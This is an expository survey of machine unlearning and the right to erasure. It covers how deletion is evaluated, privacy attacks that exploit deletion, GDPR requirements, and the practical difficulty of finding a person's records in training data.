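Retraining a model without a few people lowers its score on their photographs by 2 to 41 points. The largest drops are in MUFAC, a collection of family photographs in which the same person appears at very different ages. Some of the drop will come from losing what the model memorized from particular photographs, and some from losing what it learned about the person. The experiment cannot separate the two because it tests the model on the deleted photographs themselves. Ok and colleagues avoided this problem by holding back recordings for testing.

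The measures in the last two columns hardly agree. When Fan and colleagues deleted five people from MUFAC, the membership attack did little better than guessing, although the model had closed only 12% of the gap and still did far better on these people than a retrained model. With five people from CelebA, the model matched the retrained one closely, but the attack's AUROC was ten points from guessing. An AUROC below 50% is still informative because the attacker can reverse every guess. Anyone who relied on the attack alone would have accepted the first deletion and questioned the second. The study reports no AUROC for the retrained models, so the score a clean deletion would have produced is unknown.

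Developers sometimes delete people's data to improve a model. Vedernikov (2026), in *Not Every Subject Should Stay*, worked with videos labelled by how engaged the person in them appears. These labels are subjective, and one person's clips may all be misleading in the same way. Vedernikov ranked the people in the training data by the model's average error on their clips, then removed the one, three or five with the highest error.

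Retraining without three people's data raised accuracy on other people from 68.91% to 70.68% on the EngageNet dataset and from 64.74% to 66.20% on DAiSEE. A short adjustment to the existing model achieved 89.3% and 92.5% of those gains, using about a quarter of the compute needed for training. Brief further training on the retain set achieved only 36.7% and 23.3%. Removing five people helped less than removing three, perhaps because the data from the fourth and fifth was useful for training.

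The shares of 89.3% and 92.5% are high, but they measure accuracy on people other than those removed. The adjustment changed only the model's final layers and left the earlier ones as they were after training on the removed people. In the speech experiment, the clearest trace of the speakers was in a middle layer. A model can therefore match a retrained one on everyone else while its earlier layers keep what they learned from the removed person. Vedernikov does not claim complete erasure, which may not be necessary for cleaning a dataset.

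### Deleting a block and deleting at random

Faraji and Papagelis say that deleting a user differs fundamentally from deleting random or isolated segments, but the experiments in their main text delete only whole users. To test the difference directly, one could train three models and compare them on new data from one person: a model trained on everything, one trained without that person's records (say, 200 of them), and one trained without the same number of records chosen at random from the whole dataset. If only the model trained without the person's records did worse than the full model, the number of deleted records could not explain the difference.

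Ren and colleagues ran a similar comparison, removing the same number of recordings from either one speaker or two. With their best method, accuracy on unseen speakers was 0.702 after removing 100 recordings from one speaker and 0.708 after removing 100 from two. Results varied more with weaker methods. This comparison measures how much unlearning damages the rest of the model, but does not test whether the model retains information about the speakers whose recordings were removed.

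The design closest to a direct test comes from finance. Ye asks what should happen to a forecasting model when the licence for a year of market data expires. The models use the previous 64 days of data to predict how volatile the shares of about 480 large American companies will be over the next five days. Retraining one takes only 3 to 18 minutes, so Ye could compare 3,200 pairs of original and retrained models across five architectures and several training periods.

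A year's data can enter a model in several ways, so Ye defines four levels of deletion, each of which includes everything in the level before it. The second level applies the same idea as the temporal deletion closure and also forbids using that year's data to calculate the averages that scale the inputs.

| Level | What the developer must stop using the year for | Windows deleted for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
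| Targets | The values that the model learns to predict | 20% of all windows |
| Windows | Inputs, and the statistics that scale them | 25% more than the level above |
| Derived data | Features calculated from the year, such as rolling averages | 2% more than the level above |
| Full pipeline | Choices about the model's design and settings | The same as the level above |

The last two levels are the same here because Ye had tuned the models on earlier years, but they might differ in the clinic. If the clinic scaled everyone's EEG by an average that included the patient's readings, or chose its model partly because it worked well on her, deleting her windows would not undo either decision.

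Ye measures what a model had memorised by the difference in error on the deleted data:

memorisation gap = error of the retrained model − error of the original model

Deleting 2020, the year of the Covid crash, produced the largest gap with every architecture. Ye then ran a placebo that deleted the same number of windows, chosen at random from the whole training period. The placebo gap was close to zero, so losing a quarter of the training data does not explain the 2020 result.

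Random deletion probably does so little because the remaining windows hold much of the same information. If a developer removes a quarter of the windows at random, each trading day keeps about 360 of its 480. The retrained model still learns what the market did that day from the other companies, and from windows that start a day or two earlier or later. Deleting the whole year removes those windows too.

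However, the placebo changes two things at once, because most of its windows also come from years calmer than 2020. When Ye deleted a calm year as a single block, the gap was also close to zero. So a deleted block leaves a large gap only if it contains something the model cannot learn from the remaining data. A sharper control would delete a random half of 2020 and measure the gap on that half.

The analogy with people suggests that deleting a person whose data resembles nobody else's should change a model much more than deleting the same number of random records, while deleting someone like Amy, whose shopping matches ten other customers', may change very little. The analogy is limited because the crash affected every company in the data at once, whereas a person is usually one source among many. Deleting 2020 also removed a quarter of the windows, a far larger share than most people contribute.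 Finally, Ye measured the gap on the deleted windows, so the experiment includes no test comparable to trying new recordings by a forgotten speaker.

The experiments on market models confirm that a model can still perform well on data removed from its training. In one test, a model retrained without 2020 data still predicted which shares would be volatile that year, with a rank correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for the original model. Ye also tried a method that pushes predictions for the deleted year towards random noise. At its strongest settings, this method reduced the model's correlation on a later test year from 0.49 to 0.42, although retraining without the deleted year would not have reduced it.

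### Checking the deletion of a person

Most of these studies would have reached a wrong or incomplete conclusion without a retrained model. Ok and colleagues used one to find that the early layers' high attack scores came from ordinary differences between voices, and to learn how few errors a model should make on a forgotten speaker. Testing the original model on strangers is not a good substitute for retraining. The retrained speech model made errors on 7.06% of the strangers' words and 11.05% of the forgotten speakers', although it had trained on neither group, because the five forgotten speakers are harder to transcribe. Someone who used the strangers as the standard would have thought that the original model, with an error rate of 8.90% on the five speakers, had already forgotten them.

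The test also needs some of the person's data that the model has not trained on. Shamsian and colleagues tried a simpler version of OrthoGrad that protects only the average of the other recordings. The word error rate was 96.7% on the recordings it was meant to forget, but averaged only 64.3% on new recordings by the same speakers, with large differences between speakers. The method had suppressed the recordings it was given without reliably suppressing the speakers' voices. Similarly, after removal, a model may stop recognising the deleted files but still recognise the person.

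A patient who wants everything erased will not want the clinic to keep a recording for testing. She or an independent auditor could hold the test recording instead. The clinic could also test its unlearning method beforehand on volunteers who agree to this use of their data.

The patient's 3,599 windows cannot be counted as independent observations, because they overlap and all come from one hour of one person's brain activity. In the market data, Ye found that treating overlapping windows as independent inflated the t-statistic, a measure of how clearly a difference stands out from chance, by a median factor of 1.9. Correcting by that factor would reduce a t-statistic of 3.8, which looks very strong, to 2.0, which is borderline. Adding windows does not solve the problem, because only more training runs can show how much the models differ by chance.

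Ye therefore trains ten original and ten retrained models for each test, from different random starting points, and measures how clearly the two groups separate:

d′ = (average error of retrained models − average error of original models) / typical spread within a group

Suppose the retrained models have an average error of 0.26 on the deleted data and the original models average 0.20. If the spread is 0.03, d′ is 2 and the two groups overlap only a little. If the spread is 0.3, d′ is 0.2 and the test can barely distinguish a model that trained on the data from one that did not.

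Across 100 combinations of architecture, training period and deleted year, d′ ranged from −0.4 to 14.0 and was below 2 in 17% of them. All the deletions were exact. A test that compared single windows was even weaker. The original model had the lower error on at most 69% of the deleted windows, compared with 50% by chance.

If an auditor finds no trace of the patient, there are at least three possible explanations: the deletion worked, the model had never memorised much about her, or the test was too weak to detect what remained. To tell them apart, the auditor should first run the same test on the original model. If the test can't detect her there, it can't show that the deletion removed anything. A test that passes this check can still miss something, as happened with the MUFAC photographs, so it helps to compare the models' accuracy on her data as well as their resistance to an attack.

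All of this requires several retrained models, and a clinic that can train them could use one of them instead of the approximate method. The audit makes more sense as a way to approve a method once for use on later requests. Ye's results are discouraging for that use too. Of twelve combinations of method and architecture, only one stayed close to the retrained model in all four training periods, closing between 74% and 118% of the gap. That method raises the error on the deleted data to a fixed threshold, which happened to lie between the original and retrained models' errors for 2020. For a calmer year, the same threshold would have raised the error too far.

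## Information about a person in other people's records

The clinic's patient supplied her EEG and is also the person it describes, so the clinic can use her participant number to find every window about her. Suppose the clinic also fine-tunes a language model on its staff's emails. The patient wrote none of them, but her neurologist mentioned her tremor in a dozen. The neurologist supplied those emails, and the patient is a data subject in them.

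User-level deletion removes the data a particular user supplied. If the neurologist requests it, the clinic deletes every email the neurologist sent, regardless of whom the emails concern. If the patient requests it, the clinic has nothing to delete, because she has no email account there. Article 17 of the GDPR instead gives the right to erasure to the person the data is about, regardless of who supplied it.

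### Five hard cases

| Case | What deletion by account removes | What it leaves | Whose claims conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply that quotes an email | The original email | The same words, quoted in the reply | The person quoted, and the person who wrote the reply |
| A group chat | The requester's messages | Answers to them, and other members' remarks about the requester | The requester, and members who want their conversation kept |
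| A family photograph | Every picture the requester uploaded, including those of relatives | Pictures of the requester that relatives uploaded | The requester, and everyone else in the picture |
| A relative's genome | The requester's own genome | The DNA they share, in the relative's record | The requester, and a relative who wants to stay in the study |
| A news article | Nothing, unless the requester wrote it | The article and any copies | The person in the story, and its author, publisher and readers |

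Some of these conflicts have a reasonable compromise. A developer can cut the quotation out of the reply and keep the rest, or blur one face in a photograph. Somebody still has to decide how much a request should cover. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask whether it should cover only pictures of the requester alone, or also family photographs, or even pictures with the requester in the background.

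This kind of edit doesn't work for a genome. A daughter inherits half of her DNA from her father, so his record still contains that half after hers is deleted. If he carries the variant that causes Huntington's disease, his record still shows that she has a 50% chance of carrying it. The clinic could remove the shared half only by deleting it from his record too.

The publisher may be allowed to keep the news article online, since one of Article 17's exceptions protects freedom of expression and information. A search engine can hide links to the article while it stays online. Bogen and colleagues describe a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that required Google to stop showing certain links to people in the EU who searched for a person's name, but did not require it to remove those links from its sites worldwide. The closest equivalent for a language model is to block some of its answers,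 which leaves the training data unchanged.

### Alice's divorce

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that privacy in language depends on more than whose record the information is in. In its main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later messages Charlie about the divorce. Deleting Alice's messages leaves both of Bob's. Deleting her whole conversation with Bob still leaves his message to Charlie, in a chat that Alice never joined. Bob's question about custody is also hard to find, because it implies the divorce without mentioning it.

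The argument rests on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it was shared. Alice may be happy for Bob to know about the divorce but appalled if a public chatbot reveals it. To respect her expectations, a developer would need to know which texts reveal the secret, who may know it and in what setting, but a training set rarely contains any of this information.

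User-level differential privacy protects a person only as well as leaving out her own data would, so information about her in other people's records can still be exposed. Brown and colleagues found an email in the Enron collection in which an employee sent a colleague his own wife's social security number. She did not work at Enron, so the collection does not include her as a user who could be deleted.

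The guarantee also weakens as more people share a secret. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for a year and kept the story secret until they published it. With a user-level ε of 0.1, group privacy limits the effect of 300 people's data to a factor of e^30, or about 10^13, which is no practical protection.

Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text meant for the public. They argue persuasively that a user-level guarantee doesn't make a model "privacy-preserving". But they accept that such a guarantee works when a person's secrets appear only in that person's own text, such as a search history, and the same should be true of user-level deletion. Their remedy doesn't settle the case of the news article, because the newspaper meant it for the public but the person in it may not have.

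### Emails that belong to several people

*It's My Data Too* assigns each email to its sender and all its recipients, to protect them all. In the paper's example, Alice writes to Bob that she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the dataset assigned this email only to Alice, a user-level guarantee for Bob wouldn't cover it.

The paper's definition, fixed-graph differential privacy, treats two datasets as neighbours if the same people are on each email and the text differs only in emails that involve one user. Replacing the text of every email that a user, Bob, sent or received should therefore hardly change the model. The guarantee covers the contents of the emails, but not the fact that Bob exchanged them. A stronger version compares datasets with and without Bob and all his emails. This is closer to deletion, but according to the paper, current methods for achieving it would not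 scale even to modest models.

To train under the fixed-graph definition, the developer caps the number of emails per user. With one owner per email this is easy, but a shared email uses up part of everyone's allowance. Suppose there are five emails, involving these people:

- Alice and Bob
- Alice, Bob and Carol
- Bob and Dave
- Bob and Carol
- Carol and Dave

With a cap of two emails per person, the developer can keep at most three of the five emails, because Bob is on four of them. Finding the largest permitted set is NP-hard, so no known method finds it quickly for every large dataset, and the paper uses a simple greedy method instead.

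Assigning emails the same way would make deletion much broader. Erasing Bob would remove four of the five emails, including everything Alice sent or received. The remaining email, between Carol and Dave, could still be about the surgery.

### Forgetting a named person

In entity-level unlearning, a developer picks a person by name, collects or generates texts about them, and applies a sample-level method to those texts. *FAME* uses question-and-answer pairs about invented film professionals.

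A forget set built this way may leave out the records from which the model learned about the person. In their survey of unlearning for language models, Xu and colleagues point out that a fact may come from training records nobody has identified, and that a convenient forget set can omit some of them. If the developer generated the texts in the forget set, they may never have been in the training data, and retraining without them would then change nothing. The method can train the model to stop giving certain answers, but Xu and colleagues warn that a refusal doesn't establish that the information has been removed.

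Some facts about one person are also facts about other people. Qiu and colleagues consider this one reason that removing an entity is significantly harder than removing a text. To forget an actor completely, a model would have to lose the fact that a certain director married him, while keeping everything else about the director.

Benchmark results have been discouraging, according to the review of earlier work by Savelli and colleagues:

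- On TOFU, which has 200 invented authors, no method achieved complete deletion without making the model worse.
- On MUSE, which tests the removal of long texts, most methods only partly reduced memorisation and did significant damage to the rest of the model.
- The researchers behind BLUR argue that earlier benchmarks were too optimistic, because they assumed a clean separation between what a model should forget and what it should keep.
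- A 2024 study found that forgetting something in one language does not necessarily remove it in others.

Invented people are useful for testing unlearning because a model can't already know about them, but they make the forget set unrealistically easy to build. Nobody else has written about an invented actor, and every question-and-answer pair in *FAME* includes the person's full name. A neurologist might write "my Tuesday patient with the tremor", and a forget set based on the patient's name would miss that note.

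### What a model can say about someone it never trained on

Even a perfect forget set doesn't control what a model outputs about a person. Bogen and colleagues argue that removal acts on training records, whereas an output depends on the prompt and everything else the model has learned. In their hypothetical example, a developer retrains a model without one person's data but with data from many similar people. A user then enters some details about that person, and the model infers the person's health.

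This could easily happen to the patient. If someone tells a chatbot her age and says she has a tremor and takes levodopa, a common drug for Parkinson's, the chatbot will probably suggest Parkinson's. It can do so from general medical knowledge and the details this person already knows, without any training data about her.

Two other examples in the paper are less clear-cut. A model might generate a phone number even after the developer has removed every record containing it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. But a number generated by chance reveals little unless the model also connects it to its owner. CommonCanvas, an image generator, can draw something very like Mickey Mouse, although its training data has no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. He does appear in other people's records, since the data includes people's own photographs from Disney World, so the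 model didn't have to infer his appearance from general knowledge.

Bogen and colleagues still see a use for removal. If the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still make inferences from data that other people agreed to share. This view fits the retrained-model standard.

One reply to the paper is to narrow the term "machine unlearning". Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, reports an argument by Yoon and colleagues that it should mean only the deletion of specified training data, with separate names for suppressing, editing and refusing answers. In one experiment, Abdullah X reran the training of a billion-parameter model without 400 of TOFU's 4,000 examples. The result matched, bit for bit, that of a separate run that gave those examples no weight, but the study draws no conclusion from this about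 what the model will say.

Narrowing the term makes claims about deletion easier to check, but it does not help someone whose complaint is about a model's outputs. For such complaints, Bogen and colleagues distinguish between an inference that a company has stored and a model's ability to make that inference again. The company can delete the stored inference like any other record, but it can only try to suppress the model's ability to make it again.

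### When one person's deletion exposes another

Deleting one person's records also changes the model for everyone whose records stay. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues measured this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of the collection and used LiRA, the shadow-model attack, to measure how easily each image could be identified as part of the training data. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the experiment on the rest.

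At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the attack originally found 1.5% of members overall, but only 0.1% among the 45,000 less exposed images. Removing the most exposed images raised the share found among the others to 0.6%, about six times as high.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out chance, the smaller dataset, duplicates and limited model capacity as explanations. Their evidence suggests that an unusual image is harder to detect when there are even stranger ones like it. The effect is local. For one image, removing ten carefully chosen others raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%. For ten images picked at random, removing the 25 most influential others raised it only from 67% to 71% on average. These experiments removed images, and a person's many records might behave differently. Still, someone who controls enough of the right records could request their deletion to expose somebody else.

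*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* shows that even perfect retraining can expose information about people whose records remain. Suppose five colleagues earn 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60 thousand euros, and a program publishes the median, 40. Alice, who earns 60, deletes her record, and the program now publishes the lower of the two middle salaries, 35. By deleting her record, Alice has learned a colleague's salary that she could not have learned otherwise.

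An exact median was never very private, so the paper also constructs a statistic that is safe to publish once, with a little noise, but not after repeated deletions. The program counts how many different values appear a number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A simplified attack, without the noise, works like this:

1. The attacker contributes 300 copies of every possible value, and each honest person contributes one value that no other honest person has. Every value appears 300 or 301 times, so the remainders are 0 or 1 and the published count is zero.
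2. The attacker deletes two copies of the value 17, which now appears 298 or 299 times. The remainder is 2, and the count rises to one, only if an honest person contributed 17.
3. The attacker deletes a third copy, which returns the count to zero, and moves on to the next value.

Noise in the published counts doesn't stop the attack unless the noise is large, because the attacker can ask about many groups of values and combine the answers. A refined version of the attack needs far fewer records. Nobody is likely to publish such an odd statistic, and some existing unlearning algorithms are safe, according to the paper. The attack is still a problem for the definition, since a procedure can match retraining perfectly and leak almost the whole dataset.

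### Bob, who asked too late

Cianfarani and Cohen study how people decide whether to ask for deletion. They call requests adaptive if people can respond to the effects of earlier deletions, and collective if people can use knowledge of the whole training set. Participants in a medical study who don't know each other can only act individually, whereas members of a romance authors' guild could agree to all ask at once.

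In their example of a non-adaptive request, a company plans to publish a model's weights, and first lets the public try the model and ask for deletion. Bob finds that the model doesn't repeat his personal information, so he makes no request. The company deletes the data of everyone who asked and publishes the resulting model, which does repeat Bob's information. He can't do anything about it, because anyone can keep a copy of the published weights. In a parallel example, Alice uses a hosted model that the company updates after every request, so she can still ask for deletion when her data surfaces.

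The company could let people request deletion again after each round, though deleting Bob's data might then expose somebody else. This example is hypothetical. The onion effect makes it plausible, but that effect concerns detecting that an image was in the training data, which reveals much less than repeating a record's contents.

Cianfarani and Cohen measure how much deletion requests can reduce a model's accuracy. They prove that, in a simple setting, requesters can do more damage by coordinating. Suppose the training data has two groups that are equally common in the population, and the model learns one label for each. The model loses a group's label only if the requesters delete every record from that group. Its predictions for that group are then random, which raises its overall error by 1/4. The requesters can delete as many records as each group has on average, so in a large dataset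 any given group is small enough to delete entirely about half the time.

- People who know the sizes of the groups pick the smaller one. They fail only if both groups are too large, so they succeed 3/4 of the time and raise the error by 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 on average.
- People who don't know the sizes have to pick a group blindly. They succeed half the time and raise the error by 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

Coordination therefore makes the requests 1.5 times as damaging. In the examples the paper constructs, adaptivity helps individuals by a factor of only about 1.06. If the developer retrains after every request, adaptivity doesn't help ideal collective requesters at all, because they can work out the best set of deletions at the start.

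In the experiments, an image classifier was trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, then retrained after 9,000 of them were deleted. Its accuracy was 83.2% when the deleted images were chosen at random, 81.6% when they were chosen by an initial estimate of which images contributed most to accuracy, and 62.7% when that estimate was updated as the deletions went on. This is consistent with the proof, because the proof is about the best possible requests, while the estimate is only a rule of thumb that improves with updating. The same requests did much less harm when the developer used SCRUB instead of retraining.

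In these worst cases, the requesters want to damage the model. Each request deletes one image, so the experiments don't show what would happen if people deleted all their data. But they suggest that tests with random forget sets can underestimate how much real requests will change a model.

### Definitions of erasure for a whole interaction

The usual definition of unlearning compares two models, but cryptographers have proposed definitions that cover everything a service does with a person's data, including what it stores and shows to others. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) gave the first. It requires that after a user, Alice, deletes her data, the service's stored state and everything other people have seen look almost as they would if she had never sent any. A public noticeboard can't meet this definition, because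 people may have read Alice's notice before she took it down.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, argue that deletion and privacy are separate requirements. Under their definition of deletion, a service may keep only information that could be reconstructed from what everyone else has seen. Even a gap in message numbering could break this rule by revealing that a message used to be there.

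*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) proposes deletion-as-control. It compares the service's stored state with the state it would have if Alice had sent it nothing but everyone else had behaved as if she had. The paper proves that, for a restricted class of users, a service that meets a version of Garg and colleagues' definition also satisfies deletion-as-control. Deletion-as-control covers more situations, though, because Alice can talk freely to other people, and it applies as soon as she deletes her data.

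The definitions disagree about what should happen when Bob has quoted Alice in a message to Charlie:

| Definition | What must look the same | Can Bob's message stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | The stored state and what other people saw, as if Alice had never taken part | No, and the service could not have delivered Alice's message to Bob either |
| Godin and Lamontagne | The stored state, as reconstructed from what others saw | Yes, because Bob and Charlie have seen it |
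| Deletion-as-control | The stored state, as if Alice had sent nothing but others had acted as they did | Yes, because Bob would still have sent it |

All three are stricter than ordinary unlearning in one respect. A company could retrain its model perfectly and still fail them by keeping a private log of Alice's deletion request.

*Protecting the Undeleted* adds a definition to protect people whose records remain. Someone who sees the original output and then makes deletion requests should learn nothing more about the remaining records than the original output and the deleted values already reveal. A published total meets this definition because it exposes only the number that Alice deleted, but the median salary does not because it reveals her colleague's salary.

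## Finding which training data belongs to a person

The clinic can find all 3,599 of its patient's windows because each one carries her participant number. Most requests are harder to meet. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a crawl of the public web, then fine-tunes it on its customers' conversations. A customer called Maria Silva emails the company to ask it to erase all her data. The company then has to identify which training records are hers, and this can fail at many points.

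Losses compound across the stages of a search for a person's records. If the search has five stages and each one passes on 98% of the records that reach it, the company ends up with 0.98^5, or about 90%, of the person's records.

### Proving who is asking

The company first has to check that the email comes from Maria, because an impostor could use a deletion request to destroy her data. Making the request while logged in to her account is reasonable evidence. If she isn't logged in, the GDPR lets the company ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about her identity. California's privacy regulations suggest matching two pieces of information against what the business already holds, or three pieces plus a signed declaration if the data is sensitive or a wrongful deletion could do harm.

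None of this proves who wrote something on the web. Maria's passport shows that she is Maria Silva, but not that she posted on a gardening forum as "bluefinch82". She could prove that by posting an agreed code from the account, if the forum still exists and she can still log in.

### From the person to her files

Customer conversations are the easiest data to trace to Maria because each one has an account number, and a database query can find everything under hers. The query misses conversations from a second account that she opened with her work email, and anything she typed while logged out on her sister's tablet. The company could try to link these to her by comparing devices, locations and habits, but it would probably attribute some of her sister's conversations to Maria.

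A developer may also pseudonymise the data by replacing account numbers with random codes before training. As long as it keeps the table that links codes to accounts, it can look up Maria's code. If it has destroyed the table, it can no longer use her account to find her conversations. It would have to search the text to find even a conversation that identifies her, such as one that begins "I'm Maria Silva and my landlord won't return my deposit".

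In its survey on erasure, the EDPB found that some organisations responded to erasure requests by only replacing identifiers with codes or hiding part of a record. This masking does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

The web crawl has no account numbers at all.

| | Customer conversations | Web crawl |
|---|---|---|
| What the company can search by | Account number | Page address, and the words on the page |
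| Why it misses some of her records | Second accounts, logged-out use, destroyed code tables | Usernames, nicknames, pages that don't name the writer |
| Why it picks up other people's records | Shared accounts and devices | People with the same name |
| Who can confirm a match | The company, from the login | Often only Maria |

Page addresses can help a developer find a person's data if it has kept them. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), draft guidance from the French data protection authority, would require a developer that scrapes the web to keep the address of each page, so that it can tell people where it got their data. If Maria gives the company the address of her blog, it can then find every page it took from there. The company may still not know whether she appears anywhere else in the crawl. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible*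 (2026), a legal commentary, credits European regulators with unusual candor about this difficulty in their latest draft guidelines on scraping.

### From her files to the training batch

After finding Maria's blog in the raw crawl, the company still has to work out which training records came from it, because developers usually clean a crawl before training, partly by removing duplicates. A program finds exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each page, called a hash, and comparing the hashes. Changing a single character changes the hash completely, so near copies require a looser test, such as counting how many short runs of words two pages share.

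Removing duplicates can also hide who wrote a text. Suppose another site copied one of Maria's recipes, and the cleaning program kept the copy and discarded her page. Her recipe is still in the training data, but a search for her blog's address won't find it. To trace the copy back to her, the company needs a log of which pages the program treated as duplicates.

A language model then trains on sequences of a fixed length, so software splits long texts and packs short ones together. Suppose each sequence has 2,048 tokens and one of Maria's posts has 600. The post may share a sequence with other people's texts, or it may be split across two sequences. If it is split and the company deletes both sequences, it discards 4,096 tokens to remove 600.

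The company could instead delete only Maria's tokens, but it would need to know exactly where they start and end. If it only tells the training program to ignore the model's errors on those tokens, in many programs the model can still use them as input when it predicts the kettle review that follows. The company should therefore also overwrite them with filler.

In experiments on exact replay, Abdullah X replaced each deleted example with a dummy sequence that had no weight. The alternative is to repack the remaining examples. In four deletion tests on a small model, the two methods produced different parameters, although neither trained on the deleted examples. Both results are reasonable versions of "the model without this data", so a developer who promises to reproduce that model exactly has to specify which method defines it.

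The last link connects each training record to the batch that included it. A company doesn't need this link to retrain from scratch, but it does to restart from a saved copy of the model, because that copy must have been saved before the model trained on any of Maria's records. Abdullah X's system writes 32 bytes for every small group of records it trains on, and a separate list of record numbers in order. It generally can't reconstruct this log for a model trained without one.

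The log may save very little work. If 400 of Maria's records are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the first one appears on average 1/401 of the way through, so the company would have to repeat about 99.75% of the training. The log can also keep the numbers of deleted records as placeholders, which reveals that records were deleted.

### Labels, synthetic data and other models

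By the time training starts, the company may hold a lot of material made from Maria's conversations, such as labels from human reviewers, summaries, or practice questions that another model wrote. If a model turned each conversation into ten questions, none would include Maria's account number unless the program copied it, but some might repeat her story about the landlord.

Data lineage is a record of where each item came from and what the developer later derived from it. Xu and colleagues represent a system as a network, with an arrow wherever one component copies, derives from or stays in sync with another. To carry out a deletion request, the operator follows the arrows to everything that contains the data, derives from it or could restore it. For example, a search index that still holds Maria's conversation could put it back into the next training set. If part of the lineage is unknown,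 Xu and colleagues want the operator to disclose that separately.

Following every link in a lineage record soon leads to absurd results. If the company used a model trained on Maria's conversations to filter its next web crawl, the whole crawl would count as derived from her data. A lineage record shows only that items are connected, not which connections matter, so the company needs a rule for where to stop. A sensible one would be to include items made mainly from her data and leave out those that mix data from thousands of people. Under that rule, the company would delete the practice questions and keep the crawl.

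A model trained on another model's output raises the same problem. Suppose the company uses its large chatbot to write a million example answers, then trains a smaller model on them. The large model trained on Maria's records but the smaller one did not, so the smaller model's forget set is empty. To remove her influence completely, the company would have to retrain the large model, generate the answers again and retrain the small one. That would rarely achieve much for one customer among millions, unless the answers repeat something she wrote.

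Other organisations may hold copies too. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that erases someone's data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. CNIL recommends logging who downloads a dataset and adding a licence term that requires deletions to be passed on. Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* that a hospital that fine-tunes a vendor's model can remove a patient from the fine-tuning data, but not from the data the vendor used for earlier training.

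### When the matching rule is wrong

Suppose Maria has 400 records in the training data. The company's matching rule finds 90% of them, and 95% of the records it picks out are really hers (its precision). Then:

- her records found: 400 × 0.90 = 360
- her records left in training: 400 − 360 = 40
- all records picked out: 360 / 0.95 ≈ 379
- other people's records deleted: 379 − 360 ≈ 19

The company can make the rule stricter or looser. The middle row below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures.

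| Rule | Share of her records found | Precision | Her records left | Other people's records deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name and email address | 70% | 99% | 120 | 3 |
| Full name and town | 90% | 95% | 40 | 19 |
| Any similar name | 98% | 60% | 8 | 261 |

A precision of 95% requires a very low rate of false matches, and the larger the dataset, the lower that rate must be. A rule that works well on a company's customer list can therefore fail badly on a web crawl. To reach 95% on a million training records, the rule can wrongly pick out only about one in 53,000 of the records that belong to other people. At the same rate of false matches on 100 million records, it picks out about 1,900 strangers' records along with Maria's 360, and its precision falls to 16%.

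The errors are also not random. The 19 wrongly deleted records may all belong to another Maria Silva in the same town, who never asked for her data to be deleted. The 40 that remain probably don't include the requester's name, such as posts under a username she chose to hide her identity. How much those 40 still reveal about her depends on how distinctive they are and how large the dataset is.

The harm from a false match depends on what the company deletes. Leaving 261 strangers' records out of a training set of a million will hardly affect the model, so the company can use the loose rule for that. Deleting the strangers' original files would be much worse, so it should use the strict rule before doing so. A small medical training set is an exception, because 261 records might be all the data on several patients with a rare condition.

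In practice the company won't know that it found 90%, since that would require the full list of 400. It could estimate the figure by asking volunteers to list their own posts and checking how many the rule finds, though volunteers may be easier to find than people who use usernames to conceal their identity.

### Better matching needs more identifying data

To tell Maria from the other Maria Silvas, the company needs to know more about her, such as her date of birth, old addresses and usernames. To find uncaptioned photographs of her, it would have to run face recognition on everybody's photographs. Comparing writing styles might uncover her anonymous posts, but the same method could identify everyone else on the forum.

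Under Article 11 of the GDPR, an organisation that doesn't need to identify people, and can show that it is unable to, does not have to keep or collect extra information just to answer their requests. It must tell them, if possible, that it can't identify them. For example, CNIL says that a developer who has a collection of photographs with blurred faces need not keep the originals so that people can find themselves later. CNIL also warns that the need to answer requests can't justify overly intrusive methods.

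According to CNIL, an organisation does not have to keep identifying data solely so that people can withdraw consent, if it told them this clearly and they agreed. If the clinic had met these conditions and then thrown away its participant numbers, it might lawfully have been unable to find the patient's windows. Throwing the numbers away would protect her if someone stole the dataset, but she could no longer have her data removed.

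Article 11 lets a person supply the missing information. Maria could send the company her usernames, a photograph or a recording of her voice, and if that is enough to find her records, her rights apply to them. A later version of the guidance, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, adds that the organisation may use this information only to handle people's requests. Searching for one person who has asked is much less intrusive than identifying everyone in advance, but it works best for people who remember all their accounts.

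Opt-out lists have the same drawback. In draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, the EDPB (2026) suggests letting people object in advance by giving details that identify them on particular sites. To keep Maria out of future crawls, the developer has to keep those details for as long as it crawls. It could store hashes instead, but a hash matches only the exact spelling, and anyone who obtained the list could test whether a known email address was on it.

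### Deletion at Facebook

Facebook's paper *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed account of how often the company's programmers got deletion wrong. It also describes a system that makes programmers declare in advance, for every type of link between two items, whether deleting one should delete the other. For example, deleting an account should delete the photographs its owner posted, but deleting a photograph should not delete the account.

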